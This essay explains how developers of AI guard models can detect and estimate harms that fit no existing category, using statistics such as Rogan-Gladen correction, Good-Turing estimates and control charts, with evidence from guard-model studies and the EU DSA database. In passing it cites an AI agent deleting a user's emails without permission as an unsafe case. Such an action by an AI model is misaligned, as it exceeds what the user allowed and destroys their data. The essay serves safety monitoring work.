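
The theorems do not rule out useful detectors. Fang and colleagues also showed that detection is learnable under certain restrictions on the data and on the models the algorithm can choose from. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches more favorable results using a weaker guarantee, where the amount of training data needed may depend on the distributions involved.

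*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) criticizes common detection methods more directly. A score threshold tests whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and a distance threshold tests whether an input's features are unusual. Neither tests whether the input comes from outside the known classes. This matters because a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart.

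To demonstrate this, they trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Although dogs look quite different from cats, training had never required the network to learn the difference.

A second experiment measured the upper limit for methods of this kind. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and gave a simple linear classifier the features of both known and unknown images. A real detector would not have the features of the unknown images, yet the classifier still could not cleanly separate the harder ones. In a related test, keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required access to the unknown images, and features chosen for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others. Li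 and colleagues argue that usual remedies such as larger models, more data and an extra "unseen" class in training do not remove the underlying mismatch.

Vaze and colleagues' explanation of why better classifiers reject unknowns better partly answers Li and colleagues' objection. A more accurate classifier tends to be better calibrated, meaning that its 90% predictions are right about 90% of the time, so its low confidence should be a more reliable warning sign. However, calibration on known classes does not guarantee low confidence on unknown ones. The correlation between accuracy and rejecting unknowns is still evidence that confidence can help detect unknown items, even though it does not directly measure whether an item is unknown.

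A stronger reply is that guard models can draw on more than their taxonomy. Li and colleagues mainly criticize classifiers trained only on the known classes, like the network that had never seen a dog. A guard model built on a large language model has already been trained on text about many harms that its taxonomy omits. Similarly, Vaze and colleagues noticed that one image model that departed from their trend had been pre-trained on the "unseen" categories. A language model can also compare a conversation with the written definitions and judge directly whether any of them fits, as ProGuard does. ProGuard's modest scores suggest that this direct comparison helps but that the task remains difficult.

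### Novel is not the same as harmful

Open-set methods find inputs that differ from the training data, and most such inputs in chatbot traffic will be harmless, such as a question about a newly released film or a recipe in a language that was rare in the guard model's training data. Li and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, in which a new class appears, from covariate shift, in which the form of an input changes but its label does not. A familiar scam translated into Icelandic is a covariate shift, and a detector may flag it as unusual although it belongs under fraud.

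The useful signal is therefore "unsafe, but in no category", which combines a judgement about harm with a judgement about fit. It matters a great deal that the harm judgement comes first. In the service with 1,000,000 conversations, 10,000 are harmful, and 500 of those fit no category. A very good novelty detector might have 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If it ran on all traffic, it would flag 475 of those 500 conversations and almost 50,000 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be harmful and in no category. If it ran only on the 10,000 harmful conversations, it would flag the same 475 and only 475 others.

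The second calculation assumes that the first judgement is perfect. In practice, a guard model has to make it for a kind of harm it has never learned. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* gives the example of an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. This is unsafe under rules for agents, but the text may look nothing like hate speech, violence or a cyberattack.

### Guard models on topics left out of training

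Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested this first judgement in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Their guard model, LEG, labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and highlights the words that support the verdict. They randomly chose four risk topics from WildGuardMix, a dataset of labelled prompts, and trained one version of LEG without examples of those topics. They compared it with a version trained on the full dataset.

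The results below are F1 scores, as percentages. The last column converts them to sensitivity, assuming that all the test prompts for each topic are unsafe, which rules out false positives.

| Topic | F1, topic included in training | F1, topic left out | Implied sensitivity, included and left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% and 45% |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% and 98% |
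| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% and 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% and 100% |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG generalises well to unseen topics, and they consider its 62.2% accuracy on copyright reasonable for a topic absent from training. But their table labels that figure an F1 score, and if the label is right, LEG would have missed more than half of the copyright prompts. The samples also appear to be small. The copyright scores are exactly what LEG would get by catching 24 of 31 prompts with the topic included in training and 14 of 31 without it, and the difference on fraud could be a single prompt in 60.

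The three good results may be partly due to related topics that stayed in the training data. WildGuardMix has another category for misinformation that causes material harm, so the training data still included plenty of examples similar to the held-out disinformation. Violence and fraud also have related topics, such as toxic language and cyberattacks. Copyright has no obvious related topic, and a request to reproduce a novel contains few words that look dangerous.

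If this explanation is right, a new harm close to a known category is easy to recognise as unsafe but hard to recognise as new, so it tends to be forced into that category. A harm far from every category is easy to recognise as new, but it may look safe, in which case the guard model never passes it on. The unplaced items a developer sees would therefore mostly be harms between these extremes, which differ enough from known categories to be recognised as new but still resemble them enough to be flagged as unsafe.

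The same pattern appears in the paper's results for WildGuardMix's "Others" category of unsafe prompts. Even after full training, LEG scored 79.8 on this category, its second-lowest score among 14 categories. On the same assumption as before, that is a sensitivity of about 66%. Harms that fit no named category may therefore be under-represented among flagged items before anyone categorises them. LEG is a small model, with 86 million parameters in the version tested on separate categories, and a larger model with more general knowledge might do better.

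*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* provides evidence on the second judgement because it scores guard models separately on safety and on category. The category score is macro F1, which weights every category equally. Without extra training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 70.0% of conversations as safe or unsafe, but its category score was only 3.9 out of 100. Some of that gap is due to a mismatch between the model's taxonomy and the benchmark's. After training on the benchmark's 15 categories, the model reached 88.2% on safety and 68.8 on category.

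The researchers also kept two whole data sources out of training. On those, the same trained model still judged safety correctly 84.8% of the time, but its category score fell to 28.9. Because these sources contained known harms, the result shows that a model can assign categories poorly on unfamiliar text even when the category list is complete. It does not measure detection of new harms. In live traffic, a change in how people phrase familiar requests could therefore produce "unplaced" items without any new harm.

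The trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judged safety correctly 81.5% of the time on the new sources, but its F1 score for unsafe conversations fell from 91.3 to 36.9. Accuracy can stay high when most conversations are safe and the model labels most of them safe, even if it misses many unsafe ones. A developer counting new harms therefore needs to know how many unsafe conversations the model catches.

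RouteGuard, the guard system proposed in the same paper, has no way to report that a conversation is unsafe but fits no category. A first model sends each conversation to one or more of five specialists, covering areas such as cybersecurity and physical harm. Each specialist either names a category in its own area or returns "none". If they all return "none", the system labels the conversation safe. A simple change would be to log every conversation that the first model flagged for inspection but no specialist could categorize. Many of these would be false alarms by the first model, but some could involve a new harm.

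RouteGuard can take on a new area of harm without retraining its existing specialists. Its developers simulated this by introducing the five areas one at a time, training a new specialist for each and updating the first model. The experiment starts after someone has identified the new harm and collected labelled examples, so it tests how quickly a system can adapt to the harm but not whether the system would have detected it.

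LEG's experiment measures whether a guard model flags an unfamiliar harm as unsafe, and ProGuard's measures whether a model classifies an unsafe item as fitting no category. A warning depends on both happening in the same conversation. If a guard model flagged 45% of the conversations involving a new harm, as LEG may have done with copyright, and then classified 60% of those as fitting no category, only 27% of the conversations involving that harm would enter the unplaced count.

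## Estimating the rate and setting an alarm

A detector's raw count of unplaced items includes both real cases and false alarms. When real cases are rare, a small rise in false alarms can look like a new harm.

Suppose that in one month, 500 of the service's 1,000,000 conversations (0.05%) are harmful and fit no named category. A detector runs on all traffic and flags 80% of these 500 and 0.5% of everything else. The table compares that month with two possible next months.

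| Month | Unplaced items flagged | Other conversations flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 400 of 500 | 4,998 | 0.540% |
| Unplaced items double | 800 of 1,000 | 4,995 | 0.580% |
| False-positive rate drifts to 0.54% | 400 of 500 | 5,397 | 0.580% |

When the number of real cases doubles, the flag rate rises by only 7%, and a tiny drift in the detector can produce the same rise.

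*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model as a labeller to estimate each day what fraction of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. If the true fraction is 0.1%, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate will produce an estimate almost twice the true figure. Missed cases lower the estimate only by the fraction missed, but false positives can inflate it many times over. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable.

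Running the detector only on harmful conversations helps here too. With 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, it would flag 5.9% of them if the unplaced share were 5%, and 9.8% if it were 10%. The false-positive rate would have to triple to produce the same rise.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a developer knows a detector's error rates, it can work backwards from the flag rate to the true rate. Epidemiologists have done this since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published a formula for medical screening tests. Write π for the true rate, q for the flag rate, r for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. The detector flags a fraction r of the real cases and a fraction f of the rest:

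$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

In the first month, q is 0.53975% before rounding. Subtracting 0.5% leaves 0.03975%, and dividing that by 0.795 gives the true rate of 0.05%. When the unplaced items double, the same calculation gives 0.10%.

In practice, r and f are themselves estimates from an audit sample, and their errors carry over into the result. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

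$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{q}) + \hat{\pi}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{r}) + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{f})}{(\hat{r}-\hat{f})^2}$$

When π is tiny, an error in the estimated false-positive rate f affects the corrected rate far more than a similar error in the estimated sensitivity. If the developer estimates f from 10,000 audited conversations that are not unplaced items, the standard error of f is about 0.07 percentage points. The corrected rate then has a standard error of about 0.09 points, nearly twice the 0.05% that the developer wants to measure. Estimating f to within 0.02 points would take about 480,000 such conversations.

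*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A validation study of the rapid test had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

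The formula can also give negative rates, which are impossible. If the detector's false-positive rate fell to 0.44% and the developer kept using 0.5%, the corrected rate would be about −0.025%. Replacing negative results with zero pushes the average up. In the simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), doing this made estimates too high on average when true prevalence was at most 5% and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) was at most 95%. Keeping the negative estimates nearly eliminated the bias. A developer who averages several weeks should therefore keep the negative values.

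Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. In the example with all traffic, the false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate, so the developer badly needs the correction but can't trust it much.

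### Why one audit is not enough

Suppose a developer measures a false-positive rate of 0.5% in January and keeps using that figure. By June the rate has drifted to 0.54% and the flag rate is 0.580%. The formula, still using the January figure, gives an estimated true rate of 0.10%. The raw flag rate has risen by 7%, but the corrected estimate has doubled, even though there is no new harm.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) studies this practice of checking a classifier once and then relying on it week after week. Methods like Rogan-Gladen assume that the classifier's error rates for each class stay constant over time. Wu and Resnick tested a method of this type on simulated data that violated the assumption. With a weak classifier, it estimated the prevalence at 98% when the true value was 33%. With a strong classifier, it estimated 63% when the true value was 60%. A better classifier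 therefore makes fewer errors and also keeps the prevalence estimate closer to the true value when the check is out of date.

A detector's error rates can also change when the chatbot changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one language model grade the biology answers of two others. He measured the grader's quality as sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. The score was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. By the same reasoning, a developer should audit its guard model again whenever it releases a new chatbot.

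A new harm also undermines the correction, because nobody has measured the detector's sensitivity to it. The 80% sensitivity in the example comes from unplaced items that auditors already knew about. If the detector catches only 27% of the new harm, as in the calculation that combined LEG's and ProGuard's results, and the new harm doubles the true rate from 0.05% to 0.10%, the corrected estimate rises only to 0.067%.

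When a check flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen formula can't recover the true rate, as Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) point out in *Catching One in Five*. They examined an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. A language model graded the agent's conversations for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add notes about suspected bugs. In 114 conversations, these notes described faults in order confirmation or the shopping cart, for which the grading scheme had no category. The model scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice", a forced-fit rate of 99%, even though it had noticed the faults. A separate pass-or-fail check, used to block bad conversations, was not connected to the grades and failed none of the 220 conversations.

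### Combining machine labels with a fresh audit

Prediction-powered inference is a simpler correction that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and false positives. The developer takes the guard model's overall rate and subtracts the difference between its rate and the human auditors' rate on a random sample from the same period. If the guard model marks 5.9% of harmful conversations as unplaced, and in the audit sample it marks 5.9% where the auditors mark 5.0%, the developer subtracts 0.9 percentage points and estimates 5.0%. A new harm doesn't bias this estimate as long as the auditors recognise it.

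Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. For 10,000 harmful conversations with 1,000 audited at random, and a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, their formulas give a standard error of about 0.59 percentage points, against 0.73 for Rogan-Gladen. Using the 1,000 human labels alone gives 0.69, so in this case the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the detector.

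A developer can learn more from an audit by sampling risky conversations more often and giving each one less weight in the estimate. Pinterest does this using risk scores from its existing safety models, which made violations 6 to 11 times more common in its samples. But those models weren't built to detect new harms and may score them low. If the sampler picks one in 10 high-risk conversations and one in 1,000 of the others, a single low-scoring case counts as 1,000 conversations, so the estimate changes sharply depending on whether the sample contains one. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, relying too heavily on the scores made the uncertainty interval 2.9 times wider than a moderate setting did, even though the sample contained far more violations.

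### Estimating the share of a new class without labels

Audits are expensive, so it would be useful to estimate the share of a new harm from unlabelled traffic. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, worked out when this is possible. They assume that known classes may become more or less common, but that the examples within each class keep looking the same. One new class may also appear. The new traffic is then a mixture:

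$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,p_j(x) + w_{k+1}\,p_{k+1}(x)$$

Here p_j(x) describes what conversations in known category j look like, which the developer can learn from old labelled data. The shares w are unknown, and so is p_{k+1}(x), which describes what conversations involving the new harm look like. Without a further assumption, the equation has many solutions, because the new harm could look like anything, including a blend of the known categories.

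The estimate of a new harm's share depends on how often its conversations are assumed to have the same features as known harms. Suppose that fraud is the only known category, that 30% of fraud conversations ask for bank details, and that the new harm's conversations never do. If 27% of this month's harmful conversations ask for bank details, fraud makes up 27/30, or 90%, of them and the new harm makes up the other 10%. But if 10% of the new harm's conversations also ask for bank details, its share is 15%. If the new harm's conversations ask for bank details as often as fraud conversations do, this feature gives no information about the new harm's share.

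Garg and colleagues generalise this. The shares are identifiable only if there is a region of inputs where the new class never occurs and no known class looks like a combination of the others. They call this condition weak positivity and show by a counterexample that it isn't sufficient. Either of two stronger conditions is sufficient. Strong positivity requires each known class to have some inputs that occur in no other class. Separability requires that the new class not overlap with the known classes and that the known classes remain distinguishable from one another.

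Both conditions fail for a new harm that looks just like an old one, so collecting more unlabelled conversations can't solve forced fit. The assumption about known classes is also doubtful for harmful traffic, because people change their tactics. If fraudsters start asking for bank details in 27% of conversations instead of 30%, the calculation will produce a 10% share for a nonexistent new harm.

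Garg and colleagues also built a practical method, PULSE. It estimates how the mix of known classes has changed, resamples the old data to match, and then measures how much of the new data the old data can't account for. Across seven datasets, its average error in estimating the new class's share ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points, both on images. The error was 6.1 points on newsgroup posts, the only text dataset. The new classes in these tests made up between 22% and 64% of the data. If only 5% of traffic fit no existing category, a six-point error would be larger than the share itself. A method like this might confirm a large shift in traffic, but it is too imprecise to give an early warning.

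### The chance that the next item is of an unseen kind

An audit also contains information about harms that it has not yet turned up. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After some draws, how likely is it that the next ball has a colour that nobody has drawn yet? The Good-Turing estimate, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives it, is the number of colours drawn exactly once, divided by the number of draws:

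$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Suppose auditors read 2,000 harmful conversations. They place 1,900 in named categories, each with at least two cases, and sort the other 100 by kind. Three kinds account for 60, 25 and 9 conversations, and six kinds appear once each. The estimated chance that the next harmful conversation is of a kind not yet seen is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. If that conversation fits no named category, the estimated chance is 6/100, or 6%.

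You can check the reasoning by removing each conversation from the sample in turn and testing whether the rest of the sample contains another of its kind. Only six of the 2,000 tests find no match.

The formula assumes independent draws from a fixed mixture. Harmful traffic violates both assumptions, since one user may hold fifty similar conversations and the mixture changes over time. The estimate also depends on how finely auditors divide the kinds, because treating every odd case as its own kind produces many singletons. Stray false alarms do the same. Small samples also add noise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case expected squared error at about 0.61/n, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 percentage points for 100 items and 1.7 points for 2,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains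 that no estimator can get the unseen probability right in relative terms for every possible mixture.

Good-Turing is better for judging how complete a taxonomy is than for raising an alarm. A new harm counts as a singleton only until its second case appears, so a harm that spreads quickly and appears eight times in the next audit adds nothing to the estimate.

### A control chart for the unplaced share

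Factories have long used control charts to decide when a change in a defect rate is more than chance. The version for proportions marks an upper limit three standard deviations above the usual rate, using the formula in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*:

$$\text{upper limit} = p + 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a developer audits a random sample of 2,000 harmful conversations every week, and the unplaced share is normally 5%, or 100 items. The standard deviation is 0.49 percentage points, so a limit three standard deviations above the normal share is about 6.46%, and the alarm goes off at 130 items. A chart with both an upper and a lower limit gives one false alarm about every 370 samples on average, a standard figure also used by the statistics software maker SigmaXL. The upper limit alone gives one about every 740 weeks, or 14 years.

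Suppose a new harm starts at 0.1% of harmful traffic, its share doubles every four weeks, and auditors mark every case of it as unplaced. The other harmful traffic still has an unplaced share of 5%. After 8 weeks, the new harm makes up 0.4% of harmful traffic and the expected unplaced share is 5.38%, well within the usual variation. The expected share reaches the limit only after about 16 weeks, when the new harm is 1.6% of harmful traffic. If auditors instead force 40% of its cases into old categories, the expected share takes about 19 weeks to reach the limit.

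Random variation will sometimes push a week's count over the limit sooner. In the version without forced fit, the alarm has about an even chance of going off by week 14.

Auditing 20,000 conversations a week instead of 2,000 lowers the limit to 5.46%, and the expected share reaches it after about 9 weeks. Ten times the work therefore saves only about seven weeks. Machine labelling makes audits of this size practical, and Pinterest's typical configurations label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area. But at that scale, sampling error is no longer the main problem. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily changes come more from inconsistent labelling and shifting topics than from sample size.

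Those changes also make false alarms more common than the three-sigma formula predicts. If shifting topics raise the normal week-to-week variation in the unplaced share from 0.49 points to 0.7, the chart will give a false alarm about once a year. A developer should therefore set the limit from the variation in its own past audits. Pinterest likewise checks its alert thresholds against historical data, and it compares seven-day averages to smooth out daily noise.

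### Adding up small deviations

An ordinary control chart judges each week separately, so ten slightly high weeks in a row count for nothing. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that extra rules for such patterns make the chart quicker but also cause many more false alarms, and recommends charts that accumulate past results. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For each week t, the developer computes

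$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

where z_t is the number of standard deviations by which the week's count exceeds the baseline. The allowance k, often 0.5, removes small fluctuations, and the maximum stops a run of low weeks from building up credit. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. With k at 0.5 and h at 4.8, false alarms are about as rare as with the three-sigma upper limit.

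CUSUM is strongest when a harm grows a little and then levels off. Suppose the new harm levels off at 0.5% of harmful traffic, which adds 9.5 items to the usual 100. That is 0.97 standard deviations, so S rises by about 0.47 a week and passes 4.8 after about 10 weeks. The three-sigma chart would take about 37 weeks on average. The advantage is smaller for the harm that keeps doubling, because most of its growth comes at the end. If every count came out as expected, CUSUM would give the alarm in week 14 and the three-sigma chart in week 16.

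CUSUM also accumulates errors in the baseline. If the normal unplaced share is 5.25% but the developer has estimated it at 5%, CUSUM will give a false alarm about every 35 weeks instead of about every 14 years. An error of that size is plausible, since a baseline estimated from eight weeks of audits has a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. Continually recomputing the baseline from recent weeks doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline would then come to include a slowly growing harm.

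These methods perform worse on real surveillance data than in the calculations above. Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, inserted 300 simulated outbreaks into New York City's records of emergency department visits. They set each method to give false alarms on 5% of days. The best method, which forecasts each day from a weighted average of past data, detected 19% of the outbreaks, and CUSUM detected under 2%. No more than 6% of any method's alarms matched an inserted outbreak, although some of the other alarms may have detected real outbreaks already in the data.

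Most of these outbreaks were small, and none lasted much more than a month, so deviations had little time to add up. CUSUM should do better on a harm that grows for several months. The city's analysts had far more data than most AI developers would have about unplaced items, and they still conclude that an experienced person has to look at the alarms.

### Counting each kind of harm separately

The unplaced share responds late because it counts the new harm together with 100 unrelated items. Suppose the developer also sorts the unplaced items into groups of similar conversations and counts each group. In an audit of 2,000, the new harm starts with an expected two items a week and reaches an expected five after about five weeks. By then, the unplaced share has moved from 5% to about 5.24%.

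The table gives the week in which each method's expected value reaches its threshold, assuming the sorting puts all recognised cases of the new harm in one group.

| Method | All cases recognised | 40% forced into old categories |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limit, 2,000 audited a week | 16 | 19 |
| CUSUM, 2,000 audited a week | 14 | 17 |
| Three-sigma limit, 20,000 audited a week | 9 | 12 |
| Own group reaches seven items, 2,000 audited a week | 7 | 10 |
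| Own group reaches five items, 2,000 audited a week | 5 | 8 |

An eleven-week difference is large when the new harm doubles every four weeks. If the service has 200,000 harmful conversations a week, about 17,000 conversations involve the new harm between week 5 and week 16.

Grouping also produces more false alarms, because every group is another chance for a coincidence. Suppose the usual 100 unplaced items a week fall into 100 groups that average one item each. The chance that a given group reaches five items in a given week is only 0.37%, but with 100 groups the developer can expect a false alarm about every three weeks. If the same items fall into 50 groups that average two a week, the developer can expect two or three false alarms every week.

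Raising the threshold adds comparatively little delay. With 100 groups and a threshold of seven items, false alarms occur about once every 120 weeks, and the new harm takes only two weeks longer to reach the threshold. Larger groups need higher thresholds, set from their own past counts. These figures apply when conversations are independent. A single user who repeats the same request seven times would also set off the alarm, but counting users as well as conversations would show that the requests came from one person.

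None of these thresholds accounts for severity. A hundred conversations about a mildly annoying new scam raise the unplaced share as much as a hundred that help people build a weapon. A very dangerous new use that made up 0.05% of harmful traffic would raise the expected share from 5% to about 5.05% and put an average of one item a week in the audit, too few to trigger an alarm on the share or the group count. In about 37% of weeks, the audit would contain no case. A developer could give severe items more weight, but the weighted total would then swing widely depending on whether the sample included one. It is simpler to have auditors rate severity as they read and pass any sufficiently serious unplaced item to a specialist the same day, even if it is the only one of its kind.

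## Working out why the rate is high or rising

Suppose the weekly audit of 2,000 harmful conversations usually finds about 100 that fit no category, and this week it finds 140. That is above the alarm limit of 130, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A new harm could account for the extra 40, but so could a new guard model, a hurried reviewer or a product launch in another country.

| Explanation | Typical sign | Check |
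|---|---|---|
| A new harm | The extra items resemble one another | Search older traffic for the same kind of conversation |
| A badly drawn list | The share has been high since the list came into use | Ask several careful readers to place the items independently |
| Labellers saving effort | The share varies widely between labellers doing similar work | Ask a careful reader to relabel the "other" items |
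| A changed guard model or policy | The share jumps on the day of the change | Label the same stored conversations under the old and new versions |
| A new product or user population | The overall share moves, but the share within each product or country does not | Recalculate the share with the old mix of products and users |

It makes sense to start with the changes that the company made itself, because it knows their dates.

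### Changes in the labels, the policy and the users

If the developer switched to a new labelling model this week but kept the old model and a sample of old conversations, it can run both models on both weeks' traffic.

| Conversations | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| From before the switch | 5.0% unplaced | 6.8% unplaced |
| From this week | 5.2% unplaced | 7.0% unplaced |

The new model adds 1.8 percentage points whichever week it labels, and the change in traffic adds only 0.2, which is well within sampling error for samples of 2,000 conversations. The check is weaker if both models mislabel a new harm as the same existing category, so a person should still read some of the conversations.

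A policy change can raise the share even if the number of unplaced conversations stays the same. In the running example, 500 of 10,000 harmful conversations are unplaced, or 5%. If the company permits sexual content between adults, 2,000 conversations might stop counting as harmful. The same 500 would then be 6.25% of the remaining 8,000. Anyone looking at the raw counts can see this immediately, which is another reason to keep them alongside the percentage.

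A change in the mix of users can also raise the rate. Suppose that 4% of harmful conversations are unplaced in a company's chat app and 12% in its coding agent. If the agent's part of the harmful traffic grows from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 4.8% to 6.4%, although neither product's rate has changed. Recalculating with the old mix gives 4.8% again, so the change in mix explains the rise. Someone should still ask why the agent's rate is three times as high as the chat app's. The list of categories may have been written for chat and lack the harms that agents cause.

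Labellers can also raise the share by choosing "other" to avoid comparing similar definitions. To test for this, a careful reader relabels the "other" items from this week and from a normal week. If she moves 60 of this week's 140 items and 20 of the normal week's 100 into named categories, 80 items are left in each week, and careless labelling would account for the whole rise.

### An old gap or a new harm

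If a real increase remains after these checks, the items fit nothing on the list, and the developer needs to know how long such conversations have been arriving. Searching last year's traffic for similar conversations can help. If they were just as common then, the list has had a gap all along, but if there were hardly any, the harm is probably new.

A search for earlier examples of a harm has to cover all the old traffic, including conversations labelled safe. Last year's reviewers may have labelled similar conversations as fraud or as safe, so searching only the old "other" category could make an old harm look new.

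Comparing how careful readers label the same item can also help explain a high rate. If three readers independently agree that an item fits no existing category, the list probably has a gap. If one chooses fraud, another privacy and the third "other", the definitions probably overlap or are too vague, and rewording them might help more than adding a category.

A rise can have several causes at once. For example, a new product may bring a new harm, and the company may also have changed its guard model for the launch. The checks are most useful for estimating how much each cause contributed to the rise.

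### When the rate stays flat

The rate can also stay flat when a new harm appears, because the guard model forces those conversations into existing categories, and a flat rate triggers no alarm. For example, if the guard model labels 500 conversations involving a new harm as fraud, recorded fraud rises from 2,000 conversations to 2,500, and the fraud team mistakes the new harm for an increase in fraud.

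To catch it, reviewers have to sample the *named* categories and check whether each item fits the definition and whether the usual response would help. A random sample of 100 fraud conversations would contain about 20 of the new kind. The developer wouldn't know in advance to look at fraud, but it could read 50 conversations from each of 12 categories, 600 in all, and expect to find about 10 of the new kind.

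The same check is much less reliable early on. When only 20 of 2,020 fraud conversations involve the new harm, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one of them.

A flat rate can also come from two changes that cancel out. If managers tell reviewers to use "other" less often just as a new harm begins to spread, the rate may hardly move. Relabelling a sample stored before the instruction would show how much the instruction lowered the rate.

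### A catch-all in the EU's moderation database

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced a large public record of how companies use a catch-all category. Since September 2023, very large online platforms have had to file a statement of reasons in a public database for each moderation decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account. The statements cover social media posts, adverts and shop listings, so they are evidence about how companies label content, not about AI traffic.

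Every statement must name a category. Until mid-2025 the list had 14, and the closest to a catch-all was "scope of platform service", which covered nudity, age limits, language and geographical requirements, and goods that a platform does not allow. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first two months. The platforms put 49.06% of them in this category.

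The share was already this high when the list had just come into use, so new harms probably don't explain it. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) covers the first 100 days and examines each platform separately. Besides the category, platforms could add optional keywords, including "other".

| Platform | Most common category | Use of keywords |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Scope of platform service | "Other" on about 83% of statements, and no other keyword |
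| Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok | Scope of platform service | None |
| X | Pornography or sexualised content | A keyword on every statement, with "other" on 43% |
| Pinterest | Pornography or sexualised content | A keyword on about 88%, mostly "adult sexual material" |
| Snapchat | A mixture of scope of service, pornography and scams | A keyword on 11%, mostly for sexual abuse material |

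YouTube explained that it had not finished mapping its own categories to the EU's keywords. Its 83% therefore reflects the incomplete mapping, and would have been just as high if every video and advert had matched one of those keywords. Anyone who saw only the percentage could have mistaken it for evidence of a very large gap in the EU's list.

Platforms also appear to have saved effort. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found a second category on fewer than 0.001% of statements, although the form allows one. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) covers 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, including those from shops and app stores. Google Shopping used the same standard text to describe the facts of the case in 99.5% of its statements. Facebook cited the same section of its terms every time it invoked them.

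The list itself didn't fit some of the decisions well. For Google Shopping, the most common breach of its terms was a promotional overlay on a product image, at 37%. A list of harms such as violence, self-harm and fraud has no natural place for that, so a catch-all was the obvious choice even for a conscientious person filing the statement.

Google Shopping also dominates the database, having filed 52.2% of the statements in Kaushal and colleagues' sample. Maynard warns in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that almost any total across platforms mainly measures Google Shopping. If Google Shopping checked twice as many listings next month, the overall catch-all share could jump without any change on social media.

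### Sudden rises that nobody outside could explain

One of the large early spikes in the database came on 5 October 2023, when YouTube made 732,400 moderation decisions, against a daily median of 112,800. Almost all disabled adverts for being outside the scope of the service, and YouTube reported making them without automation. Trujillo and colleagues find that implausible, but could not investigate further with the data available.

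Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, tried to find out whether the June 2024 European Parliament elections had caused such spikes. They collected 1.58 billion statements from the months around the elections, picked out some of the days with unusual volumes or delays, and compared those days' statements with statements from the surrounding days.

On 10 May 2024, TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on the grounds that they were outside the scope of its service. On 21 July, YouTube's automatic systems acted against adverts for "other restricted businesses". In both cases the researchers could see which kind of decision had increased, but the labels were too general to show why. YouTube's restricted businesses include services connected with government documents, for example, so the increase may have been linked to an election, but the researchers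 could not confirm this.

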